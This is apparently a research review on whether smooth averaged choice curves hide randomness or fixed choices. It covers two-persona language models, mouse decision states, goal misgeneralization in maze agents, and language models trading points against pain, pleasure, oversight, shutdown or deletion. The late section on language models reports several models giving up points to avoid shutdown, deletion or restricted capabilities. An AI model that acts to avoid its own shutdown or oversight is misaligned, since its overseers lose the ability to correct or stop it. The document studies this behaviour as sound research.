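|---|---|---|
| English | Correct answer, 90% | Refusal, 98% |
| Chinese | Refusal, 98% | Correct answer, 88% |

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the Alice-and-Bob model by reinforcement learning on label A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Training on label B instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero. With Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and again fell to zero under the other.

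Training leads one character to take over, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the characters' behavior stays fixed and training changes only *w*, the probability of Alice. If Alice earns an average reward *r* and Bob earns nothing, the researchers' equations imply that the logarithm of the odds *w*/(1 − *w*) grows at the rate 2*rw*(1 − *w*). This rate is positive whenever *w* is between 0 and 1, so *w* keeps rising toward 1. If several characters tie for the highest reward, those that start with larger shares gain relative to the others.

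The same happened with more characters. In one experiment, each of twenty characters answered under a different set of three labels out of six. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered under those three, and accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero. In another experiment, the labels were years, and each character stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved the model from one character to the next, but its accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero.

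Sampling temperature can also distort the measured accuracy. The probability of Alice had about doubled, so accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it rose only from 40 to 63%. Barzdukas and colleagues realized that they had measured accuracy at temperature zero, where greedy selection turns small imbalances between the names into fixed choices. They would expect an accuracy of 40% if Alice was slightly ahead on about 63% of the questions. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, accuracy did double, from 30 to 60%.

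Temperature therefore changes which reading fits this model. At temperature 1, repeated runs of one question produce both names, and the name determines the rest, as in the episode-level mixture reading. At temperature zero, each question always produces the same name, so a 50% share of Alice would mean that half of the questions favor her, as in the uncontrolled-features reading. Unfortunately, the paper describes its measurement of the names in two ways. According to its remark on temperature, they were read from token probabilities, but according to its appendix, they were counted in temperature-zero answers during reinforcement learning. Both descriptions agree that token probabilities were used for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

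The researchers deliberately put the two characters into the model and present the result as an existence proof. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a mixture.

### States that last for many trials

Researchers cannot save an animal's memory or read its plan, but a long record of its choices can still show whether something persists from one choice to the next. Mice and rats that judge a sight or sound often make errors even when the right answer is obvious. Psychologists call these errors *lapses*, and they can make up 10 to 20% of trials.

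The classic model treats lapses as independent events. On each trial the animal either uses the stimulus or, with a fixed probability, ignores it and guesses:

P(right) = γ_R + (1 − γ_R − γ_L) / (1 + e^(−*x*·*w*)).

Here *x* describes the trial, *w* gives the weight of each feature, and γ_R and γ_L are the probabilities of a right or left choice that ignores the stimulus.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, used a *hidden Markov model* instead. In this model, the animal is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own weights. After every trial it stays in that state or switches, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The classic model is the special case with two states, "use the stimulus" and "guess", in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one. The paper also gives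 a three-state example whose averaged choice curve is indistinguishable from the classic model's, so only the order of the choices can separate the two.

They fitted both models to the choices of 37 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. The models included the pattern's contrast, a constant bias, the previous choice and the previous correct side. Three states described most of the mice well. In the "engaged" state, a mouse relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, it was biased to the left or to the right. One mouse chose correctly in 80% of all trials, 90% of engaged trials and only about 60% of biased ones.

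If an animal stays in a state with probability *k* after each trial, its average stay is 1/(1 − *k*) trials. The median across mice was 24 trials for the engaged state and 13 and 12 for the two biased states. Under the classic model with a lapse rate of 20%, the average run of lapses would last 1.25 trials.

The three-state model predicted new choices better than the classic model for all 37 mice, although its average accuracy was only 2.8% higher. Such small gains add up over many trials, so for the mouse just described, 900 test choices were about 10²⁴ times as probable under the three-state model as under the classic model. Ashwood and colleagues also tested a model in which the weights drifted gradually instead of jumping between states, and it did worse for every mouse. Response times, which the model had not used, differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice.

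The number of states is less certain. Models with four or five states predicted choices slightly better than the three-state model, which the researchers chose partly because it was easier to interpret. For mice in a second task, three and four states predicted choices about equally well, and the researchers chose four. Among 27 people who judged moving dots, models with two or three states did better than the classic model for 24, but the two states that fitted most people both reflected fairly attentive behavior and differed mainly in bias.

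### Are lapses a form of exploration?

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues instead explain lapses as deliberate tests. An animal that has perceived the stimulus but isn't sure what each action is worth can learn by sometimes trying the one that seems worse. If so, lapses should become more common when the animal is less certain.

In one experiment, rats judged whether flashes, clicks or both came at a high or a low rate. They chose the right port for "high" and the left port for "low", and received water there if they were correct. Lapses occurred in 6% of trials with both signals, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. To test whether two signals might reduce lapses by holding attention better, the researchers added trials in which the flashes came at an uninformative rate. These trials were just as noticeable as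 those with two informative signals, but the rats lapsed more often.

The experimenters then changed the reward on one side only. If rats lapse because they aren't attending, lapses at both high and low rates should change, since a guessing rat doesn't know which kind of trial it is in. If lapses are errors of movement, neither should change. A larger reward on the right reduced lapses and a smaller one increased them, but only at high rates. The experimenters also mixed in "sure bet" trials, in which a light showed where the water was. The rats chose correctly in about 99% of these, whatever the rewards.

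These results are evidence against inattention and motor slips, but persistent states could also produce some of them. If a smaller reward on the right made a rat spend more time in a left-biased state, errors would increase at high rates and could stay the same at low rates. Time spent in each state doesn't as easily explain the difference between one signal and two, because the trial types came in random order, so a state that lasts a dozen trials can't depend on the type of the next trial. But a biased animal that still gives the stimulus some weight would make fewer errors when the evidence is stronger.

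Long runs of errors don't rule out exploration either. Pisupati and colleagues found that the lapse rate on a trial depended on whether the previous trial was rewarded, so an animal that keeps revising its estimates could explore in bursts. Ashwood and colleagues themselves mention exploration as a possible cause of their states.

Later work connects the states to the animal's circumstances. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, mice used left-biased strategies mainly in blocks where the stimulus favored the left, and right-biased strategies mainly where it favored the right. At least some biased states may therefore be useful responses to the task. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links performance states to the animal's arousal and movements, which provides evidence for the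 states beyond the choices themselves. But arousal could also affect how much an animal explores.

Combining the two methods in one experiment could decide between the accounts. Researchers would change the reward on one side during long sessions and fit the hidden Markov model to the same animals' choices. If lapses are separate exploratory choices, the change should alter the error rate within the engaged state, and the errors should remain scattered. If lapses come from lasting strategies, the change should mainly affect how often the animal enters a biased state and how long it stays there. Sure bets during biased runs could also help distinguish the accounts. An animal that has stopped using the stimulus should sometimes fail them, while an exploring animal should pass because there is nothing to learn. The cue would have to be less obvious than a light at the correct port, because a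 light might attract even an inattentive rat.

### Persistence in a fishing game

An agent that sticks with one goal can also mislead an observer when the goal becomes more valuable as the agent pursues it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game that psychologists designed to study people who stay with a goal too long. The player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each turn brings a new offer of all three, and switching to a different animal empties the net of its earlier catch. Even so, sudden changes in the offers often make switching the better choice.

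The *indifference point* is how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or leave. It is 0 for an optimal player and positive for one who stays too long. It averaged 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.67 for Qwen3 32B and 4.55 for GPT-5. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, scored −1.68 because it switched too readily, perhaps partly because it often gave invalid answers that the researchers had to resample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and switched only once in each of those. The offers came in random order, so it was not just picking the first one listed.

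A positive indifference point shows more persistence than the net's value justifies, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model that reconsiders every turn could also produce one by overvaluing a half-full net or by tending to repeat its past choices, which the prompts included. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model a half-full net with no record of who filled it, or with a record that shows a different animal.

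The main experiment of Molinaro and colleagues raises the same question. On each trial, the models chose which of six potions to brew, without knowing the recipes at first. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the same potion as on the previous trial about 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. In all fifty of Claude's runs, the most frequent choice was the first potion on the list, so the layout of the prompt seems to have fixed its goal. GPT-5's most frequent choice varied in position from run to run. A lucky early success, which stays in the prompt, may have fixed its goal for the rest of the run, but a model that chose afresh on each trial would also return to a recipe that worked. Differences between the ten versions of the game, each used for about five runs, may also have contributed to the variation in GPT-5's choice. Comparing runs of the same version would show how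 much of that variation was chance, and editing the early successes out of the prompt would show whether they kept GPT-5 on its potion.

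## What lies behind the smooth curves of maze-solving agents?

The closest real counterpart to the coin-and-exit example is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for a corner. Across thousands of mazes pooled together, its chance of reaching the cheese falls gradually with distance. Other researchers have tested more than a thousand maze agents on pairs of colored objects. None of these studies measured repeat agreement, but their designs and side results narrow down where the variation came from.

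### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

During training, the cheese always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The mouse started at the bottom left, and the episode ended with a reward when it reached the cheese. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and computes a probability for each of the four moves and for staying put. It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current picture.

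In the 2023 tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The mouse often went to it, but in one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and still went to the top-right corner. To find out what determines which goal the mouse pursues, Mini and colleagues ran it once in each of 10,000 random mazes. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and split only once, at the decision point. The researchers removed mazes that had no decision point because the cheese was on the way to the corner, as well as mazes with the cheese in the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

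They then tried to predict the outcome by *logistic regression*. This method multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability with the same S-shaped function that softmax produces for two options. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest. The more detailed account comes from two members of the team, Peli and Alex:

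| Features in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Steps from the decision point to the cheese | 75.4% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese | 76.1% |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner | 77.3% |
| These three distances together | 82.4% |
| The three distances and the steps from the cheese to the corner | 84.1% |
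| These four and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the training block | 84.5% |

All three distances had negative weights, so the farther the cheese was from the decision point or from the corner, the less often the mouse got it. Peli and Alex add that the distances affect the mouse's behavior fairly smoothly, "without rapid jumps or thresholding".

The regression can't support that last finding, because a logistic function is smooth whatever the data look like. If the mouse always gave up at exactly ten steps, the regression would still fit a smooth curve, only a steep one. The raw share of runs that reach the cheese at each distance would be better evidence. The discussion under the original post by Mini and colleagues includes a similar map of how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the corner. The relationship is clear but not linear, and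 inside the training block the mouse always succeeded. But each region of the map pools at least 35 different mazes, so even a perfectly smooth map would be an average over mazes, as ambiguous as the experimenter's curve.

### What one run per maze leaves open

A choice can depend on context and still be random, but Mini and colleagues reason that if features of the maze predict the goal, the choice depends on context and is not random. Their results do rule out a mouse that goes for the cheese with probability 0.714 in every maze, since no feature could then improve on a success rate of 71.4%.

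A hypothetical wavering mouse goes for the cheese with probability 0.824 in 83% of the mazes and with probability 0.176 in the others, and we can tell from the three distances which kind of maze it is in. A hypothetical consistent mouse always makes the same choice in a given maze. The three distances predict this choice correctly in most mazes, but in 17.6% of them some other feature reverses it. Both mice reach the cheese in 71.4% of single runs, and the regression predicts each mouse's choices correctly 82.4% of the time. If each mouse ran the same maze twice, the wavering mouse would end at the same goal both times in 71% of cases, and the consistent mouse would do so in every case.

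Because the regression predicted 84% of the outcomes, the upper limit on prediction derived earlier implies that two runs of the same maze would agree at least 73% of the time on average. If the mouse had the same probability in every maze, they would agree 59% of the time. Differences between mazes therefore account for at least a third of the variance in the outcomes, and possibly all of it. Running each maze a second time would have given a single estimate instead of this wide range.

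Smooth averages are usually explained as a mixture of episodes in which the agent makes different choices and sticks to them. This network has no memory, so it can't store a choice for the rest of an episode. But one random move at the decision point may still determine the episode's outcome if the mouse rarely turns back.

Mini and colleagues also remark that sampling the actions adds a lot of noise to the runs. Some of the policy's choices are therefore random, though this noise could affect the route more than the goal. Peli and Alex point out that it could distort the effect of distance, because a longer path to the cheese requires more random moves to go right. Suppose the mouse always enters the branch with the cheese, but at every later step has a 2% chance of turning back and leaving for the corner. It would reach cheese that is 5 steps away in 90% of runs and cheese that is 30 steps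 away in only 55%. The averaged curve would slope down with distance even though the choice at the decision point never varied.

### What the action probabilities add

To avoid this problem, Peli and Alex judged the effect of path length by the probability the network gives the first move toward the cheese at the decision point.

For an overview of a whole maze, the team draws an arrow on every square. Its horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. The arrows show where the mouse tends to go, but they don't show some kinds of indecision. An arrow has length zero both when the mouse moves up or down with probability 1/2 each, which gives a policy entropy of 1 bit, and when it is certain to stay where it is, which gives an entropy of 0.

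The arrows also help answer whether the mouse has the same goal throughout an episode. Peli and Alex suspect that its priorities shift with its location. They note that statistics about the decision point alone can't show such a shift, because those statistics cover only one moment of each run.

Mini and colleagues tested a change to the network by measuring the decision-point probabilities in 100 mazes. They recorded the network's internal activity with and without the cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was walking. The probability of the first move toward the cheese dropped substantially. The cheese had therefore been influencing that move, which was not just a habit that happened to lead to the cheese.

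An experimenter could learn how many of the regression's errors are due to chance by computing the same probability for all 5,239 mazes in the unmodified network and counting the values that are far from both 0 and 1.

### What the edited mazes add

Across the test mazes, steps to the cheese and straight-line distance to it have a correlation of 0.886, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. When the researchers dropped either one from the three distances, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, because the other provided most of the same information.

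Editing a maze by hand can separate the effect of path length from that of straight-line distance. In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues moved walls to lengthen the route from the decision point to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese. Peli and Alex say that such edits reliably have this effect, though they call their experience extensive but not rigorous and give no count. The edits are still better evidence than the regression that path length matters, because the regression could have picked up something that is only correlated with long paths.

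The evidence is weaker for straight-line distance to the cheese. Mazes that differ in this distance but not in path length are hard to construct, and the few edits gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out of the regression did not reduce its accuracy. The team also fitted the three distances to 13 networks trained with cheese blocks of different sizes, including the main one, using about 550 mazes for each. Steps to the cheese and distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all 13. Straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative weight in nine, zero weight in three and a positive weight in one.

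Another pair of mazes shows how an unrecorded feature could produce a graded curve. In one, the mouse leaves its route to the corner and walks four squares to fetch the cheese. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a detour of two squares. No single threshold for path length could produce both choices. If an experimenter varied only the path length and let the cheese's distance from the corner differ between mazes, she would get a gradual curve even from a mouse with a sharp threshold at each distance. This distance has a large effect in the actual data, where leaving it out lowers the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%.

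A later study of the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), found something closer to a sharp boundary. It removed all the walls and compared the mouse's action probabilities on every square with and without cheese. Wherever the cheese was, it changed the mouse's behavior strongly nearby and hardly at all far away, with an abrupt transition between the two. In the network's later layers, the cheese's effect on internal activity had largely faded about four squares away along the diagonal.

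Abrupt changes in single mazes can produce a smooth average if the boundary lies at different distances in different mazes. But an empty maze is unusual for this network, and even without cheese, the mouse had no clear direction in the middle of it. The study also judged its arrows by eye and did not record which goal the mouse reached. Its results are a reason to plot a separate curve for each walled maze, which nobody has yet done for this mouse.

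Together, the cheese studies rule out a uniform random choice, a goal held in memory, and a choice determined by path length alone. The mouse could still choose at random with probabilities that depend on several distances, make a choice determined by those distances and other features, or do a mixture of the two.

### Color or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably went to the gem, as if they had learned to look for the color and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated the experiment with 100 agents in smaller mazes. The agents differed only in their random training seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes.

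Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference, although they were just as competent. (A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object in these mazes, and one that moves at random needs 96.) When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colors. An image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is strong in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and training favors neither. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks like its goal and a red line doesn't. In a further experiment with black backgrounds, the agents' preferences between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. The channel therefore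 accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color or shape.

Averaging over all the agents would hide this result. If half of them always chose the green line and half always chose the yellow gem, the pooled share for each would be 50%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead plotted every agent separately, which shows that much of the variation lies between agents.

It is harder to tell what an agent without a preference does in a single maze. It may choose at random, or it may accept either object as its goal and walk to the nearer one. In the second case, the layout determines its choice in nearly every maze, but its choices still split evenly across mazes. With one run per maze, the two kinds of agent look the same. Like the cheese network, these agents have no memory, so neither kind can be holding on to a goal it chose at the start.

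Because all the agents faced the same mazes, the existing data would allow a partial test of whether they choose at random or respond to features of the maze. Suppose two agents each choose the gem half the time. They will pick the same object in about 500 of the 1,000 mazes if both choose at random, and in nearly all of them if both go to the nearer object. Agreement well above 500 would show that features of the maze influence the choice. A count near 500 would be inconclusive, since the two agents might be responding to different features.

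### Two ways to misread a share

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the agents in the original experiment often couldn't see the objects. The program draws each maze as a picture 512 pixels wide and shrinks it to 64 pixels before the network receives it. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide and high. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

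This could make an agent appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose an agent likes both objects equally. If it can see only one of them, it goes there, and otherwise it reaches each half of the time. If the objects vanish independently, the agent sees only the gem in 40% of the mazes and only the line in 10%, so it ends at the gem in 65% of them. An observer might conclude that it moderately prefers gems. A person can't notice this uncontrolled difference in visibility in the full-size picture. The researchers found it by looking at the picture the network receives, and they removed it by redrawing the objects and using only five-by-five mazes.

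The other problem is accidental contact, as with the CoinRun agent that picked up coins lying in its path. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object before reaching the line in about 20% of runs, so the researchers treat a share of 80% as a full preference.

Without this baseline, an observer might take the missing 20% for randomness. The correction for intermediate shares is simple if accidents are equally likely in both directions. When an agent aims for the line in a share *w* of its runs, it reaches the line first in a share

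0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*).

An observed share of 65% then means the agent aimed for the line in 75% of runs. The 20% figure applies only to these small mazes, and an experimenter who uses other mazes has to measure it again. In the cheese study the problem hardly arises, because every maze has a decision point and the cheese never lies on the direct route to the corner.

### A score for every object

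The object scores of Brown and Young come from 298 agents trained to reach objects of a certain color and shape, some of them on one goal and some on two goals in succession. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs that can be formed from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they fitted the scores *V* with the formula that rates chess players:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400)).

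This is again a logistic curve, now with the difference in scores on the horizontal axis. When A's score is 200 points higher than the other object's, the agent reaches A first in 76% of the episodes that end at one of the two objects.

The scores were fitted on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the more frequent choice in the rest with 89.73% accuracy. Pairs in which the two shares differed by less than ten percentage points did not count, because a prediction means little in a near tie. The accuracy is for totals, so an agent that picks A in 60 of 100 episodes counts as preferring A just as one that picks it in all 100 does. It therefore can't be compared with the 82.4% in the cheese study, which is for single runs.

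The layout varied between episodes within a pair. The maze generator makes each of 64 cells a wall with probability 0.2 and puts the agent and the objects in random free cells, so distances, directions and obstacles all change. Brown and Young don't specify whether the agents sampled their actions in these tests or always took the most probable one. If they always took the most probable one, every intermediate share must come from differences between layouts. If they sampled, some randomness is likely, since the training included a small entropy bonus.

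A good logistic fit can't settle this, because an agent that never chooses at random can produce one too. Suppose an agent values a cross three steps more than a ring, and a ring three steps more than a diamond. It subtracts the number of steps to each object from the object's value and goes to the one with the higher result. On an open eight-by-eight grid, with the agent and the objects in random places, it chooses the cross over the ring in 79% of layouts (counting a tie as half). In the other 21%, the ring is so much closer that it wins. The ring beats the diamond equally often. From these two shares, the logistic formula predicts that the cross will beat the diamond in 94% of layouts, and the true share is 95%. With 100 episodes per pair, chance alone typically moves such a share by about two points, so the scores would seem to fit this agent almost perfectly.

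The data do rule out some simpler explanations. Where a share is far from both 0 and 100%, the agent can't be following a ranking that ignores the layout, unless accidental contact explains the exceptions. The accuracy on new pairs also rules out preferences with no consistent order. Again, the agent can't be holding a goal in memory, because the network sees only one picture at a time. Graded randomness and fixed choices that depend on the layout both remain possible.

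Brown and Young could help separate these explanations with a small addition to their analysis, predicting individual episodes from the difference in path length as well as the difference in scores. If the predictions became nearly perfect, the layouts would have produced most of the variation. If they hardly improved, that would rule out path length as the main cause, though other features of the layout could still matter. Running each saved maze a second time would test the effect of all these features together.

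### Finding the features that fix a choice

Repeated runs can show that some feature of the maze matters, but not which one. They also show whether a search is worthwhile, because the agreement between runs sets a ceiling on how accurately the choices can be predicted. If two runs of the cheese mazes agreed only 73% of the time, a regression that is right in 84% of cases would leave almost no room for improvement. If they agreed 95% of the time, there would be a better rule, with accuracy at least 11 percentage points higher. That rule might use new features, or it might combine the same distances in a way that a weighted sum can't express, such as a threshold.

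A variable that looks like a statistical accident may reflect a missing feature. When Peli and Alex added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the new variable had a positive weight. With the three distances held constant, a longer route between cheese and corner made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. The variable has a negative weight when used alone. They decided not to interpret it, partly because it matched no intuitive mechanism.

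The added variable has a simple explanation, however. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision point. Its length is the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, which the regression already contains, plus the number of steps from the decision point to the corner. Adding the full length therefore gives the regression the second distance. A positive weight means that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther from the decision point, just as a distant exit would favor the coin. A reader of the original post suggested the same explanation for a related variable. It would also explain why the gains from other variables that Peli and Alex tried in fourth place weren't additive, since several of them could be proxies for this distance.

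An experimenter who has no candidate can look for one by comparing pairs of mazes that are nearly equal in every recorded distance but in which the mouse goes to different goals. She might find, for example, that the route to the cheese begins upward in most of the mazes where the mouse takes it. She should use only mazes in which several runs agree. Otherwise many pairs will differ by chance alone, and she may find a pattern in noise.

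She can then test the candidate by changing only that feature, checking that the recorded distances have stayed the same, and recomputing the probability at the decision point. For the distance to the corner, she would lengthen the route between the decision point and the corner and leave the branch with the cheese unchanged. Dozens of edited pairs, chosen before she looks at the results, would be more convincing than a few striking examples.

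Swapping an object is easier than moving walls because it leaves every distance unchanged. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes this test on an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem. As the agent walked through a T-shaped maze, the researchers repeatedly swapped the object at the end of the path and recorded the network's activity with each one. The activity rose and fell almost identically for all four objects, but its level differed. The walls, the agent's position and the path were the same, so only the object could have caused the difference.

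The same agent also walked through a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so it could go to any object first. It took the blue key first in 93% of runs. The researchers varied the objects' positions between runs, so the other 7% may come from chance or from particular placements in which the agent always goes elsewhere first. Repeating the placements from those runs would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also added a constant to the activity of one layer, and at a value of 4.8 the agent took the green key first in 94% of runs. The share of runs in which it took the green key first, plotted against the constant, is another averaged choice curve, and it needs the same check before it can be read as a gradual change of preference in each maze.

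Editing a network's internal values can reveal features that nobody would think of changing in the maze. Mini and colleagues identified eleven groups of these values, called *channels*, that appear to track the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the contents of these channels with values from another maze. The most probable action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels must therefore also carry some information about the rest of the maze, which was enough to change the action in those 11% of cases.

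## What lies behind the graded choices of language models?

The maze studies never compared repeated runs of the same layout. With language models, a repeat takes only one more query. Several research groups have run identical prompts dozens of times, so their results can show whether a graded curve is still graded within a single instance.

### Points against pain and pleasure

In 2024, Keeling and colleagues tested whether language models would give up points in a game to avoid pain or gain pleasure. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and the prompt told it to get as many as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brought a moment of pain. In another, picking 2 brought pleasure. Both were stipulated, meaning the prompt announced them and nothing else happened to the model. The researchers varied the announced intensity, using either numbers from 1 to 10 or a series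 of verbal descriptions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each had at least one version of the game in which most answers favored points up to a certain intensity of pain or pleasure, and most avoided the pain or sought the pleasure beyond it. Llama 3.1 405B responded more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity. The majority can switch without a sharp change in behavior, since it switches whether the share of answers favoring points drops from 55% to 45% or from 100% to zero.

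*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also reports that some models misread the verbal scale, treating "extremely mild" pain as severe, perhaps because of the word "extremely". If a model ranks the steps of a sweep differently from the experimenter, its curve can look erratic even if its preference is stable.

### From pain to deletion

Mikaelson and colleagues kept the game but replaced pain with consequences that could plausibly matter to an AI system. Picking 3 now led to less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The prompt rated each consequence from 0 to 10, where 0 meant that it would not happen. The researchers tested eight models on all six consequences, for a total of 48 combinations, and ran each exact prompt 50 times.

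For each combination, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of runs that picked 3. The rank had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. They report that the fitted curve crossed one half somewhere on the scale in 15 of these 23, but their list of fitted values contains 16. Of the 48 combinations, they found a coherent pattern in only five, a weak trade-off in 17 and no trade-off in 26.

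Some fitted switch points lie outside the scale, where no model made any choices. For GPT-5 and restricted capabilities, the curve crosses one half at rank 16, but the scale ends at 10. For GPT-4o and shutdown, it crosses at −5.6, and the fitted share at rank 0 is only about 10%. GPT-4o thus usually gave up the third point even when the prompt ruled out a shutdown, so the mention of shutdown seems to have mattered more than its degree.

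The figure of five probably understates how many of the curves were orderly. To count as coherent, a combination needed a significant and fairly large effect, and its share could never move in the wrong direction from one rank to the next. GPT-4o's fitted curve for restricted capabilities falls smoothly from 99% at rank 0 to 6% at rank 10, yet the researchers classified the combination as unstable. With 50 runs per rank, a model that chose at random with exactly these probabilities would fail the last condition about two thirds of the time, because chance would put at least one neighboring pair of shares in the wrong order.

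All 50 runs at a rank used the same prompt, so these data also show whether choices varied between runs of one prompt or only between prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 in every run at rank 0 of the deletion scale and in none at rank 1 or above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same complete switch between ranks 4 and 5. For both models, repeat agreement was 100% at every rank, so the prompt determined the choice.

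When the penalty was a restriction of its capabilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share instead fell gradually across almost the whole range from 100% to zero, and the fitted curve is close to one half at rank 5. Identical prompts therefore produced different choices, so an unrecorded feature of the prompt can't explain the variation. The randomness might have entered when the model wrote its answer or earlier, in its hidden reasoning. For a model like GPT-4o, which replied with a single digit and no reasoning, the stochastic-policy and episode-level mixture interpretations are the same, as they are in a maze with only one fork.

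### Twelve models and nine offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, although any offer is better than nothing. A language model that does the same may be weighing the outcomes, or it may be repeating text about the game from its training data.

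To separate these explanations, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who wants points should reject any offer below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 are the informative ones, because the human habit is to accept them. But in the original design, the same model made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never made an offer in this range.

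Bin Tareaf therefore gave twelve models with downloadable weights a fixed schedule of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each offer and a temperature of 0.7. The models' thresholds for accepting an offer responded to the new payoffs as follows:

| Threshold when rejection pays 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Moves to where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| Moves partway | 2 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 2 |
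| Does not move | 3 |
| Appears for the first time, at 30 points | 1 |
| Does not exist | 3 |

By this count, nine of the twelve models had a threshold in the altered game, and five had moved an existing one. Three models' thresholds did not move, but two of these models, Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5, had rejected nearly every offer even when rejection paid nothing, so they hardly had a threshold in the usual sense.

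Only a small version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model in the group trained to reason, responded correctly. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as a person might in the ordinary game, and lost a few points each time it accepted one of these. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting.

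An overall rejection rate would hide most of these differences. Suppose a model faces all nine offers equally often and rejects two thirds of them. It could be rejecting the six offers below 40 every time and accepting the other three, which is the best strategy. It could also be rejecting each offer with probability 2/3, or rejecting the six highest offers and accepting the three lowest. Similarly, a model that rejects everything seems to follow the new payoffs if we look only at its overall rate.

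The rejection rates for each offer are much more informative, but with twenty games their standard error can be as high as 11 percentage points. The random seeds controlled the order and pairing of the agents as well as the sampling, so the twenty games may not have used exactly the same prompt. A rate near 50% at one offer is still good evidence of randomness, though not quite as good as 50 runs of identical text.

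### Answering or abstaining

In the bargaining game, the experimenter sets the swept quantity, but it can also be something that varies between questions, such as the model's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured its confidence on each question by recording the probability it gave its chosen answer and rescaling these probabilities to match how often it was right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time.

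To find out when GPT-4o abstains, they fitted

P(abstain) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty))].

GPT-4o answered each question 20 additional times, with the options in varying order, and the question's difficulty score is the share of those answers that were correct. The fitted equation gives a switch point, which is the confidence at which P(abstain) is one half, and a steepness. The researchers express the steepness as a *policy temperature*, 1/|β₁|, which is smaller for a steeper curve.

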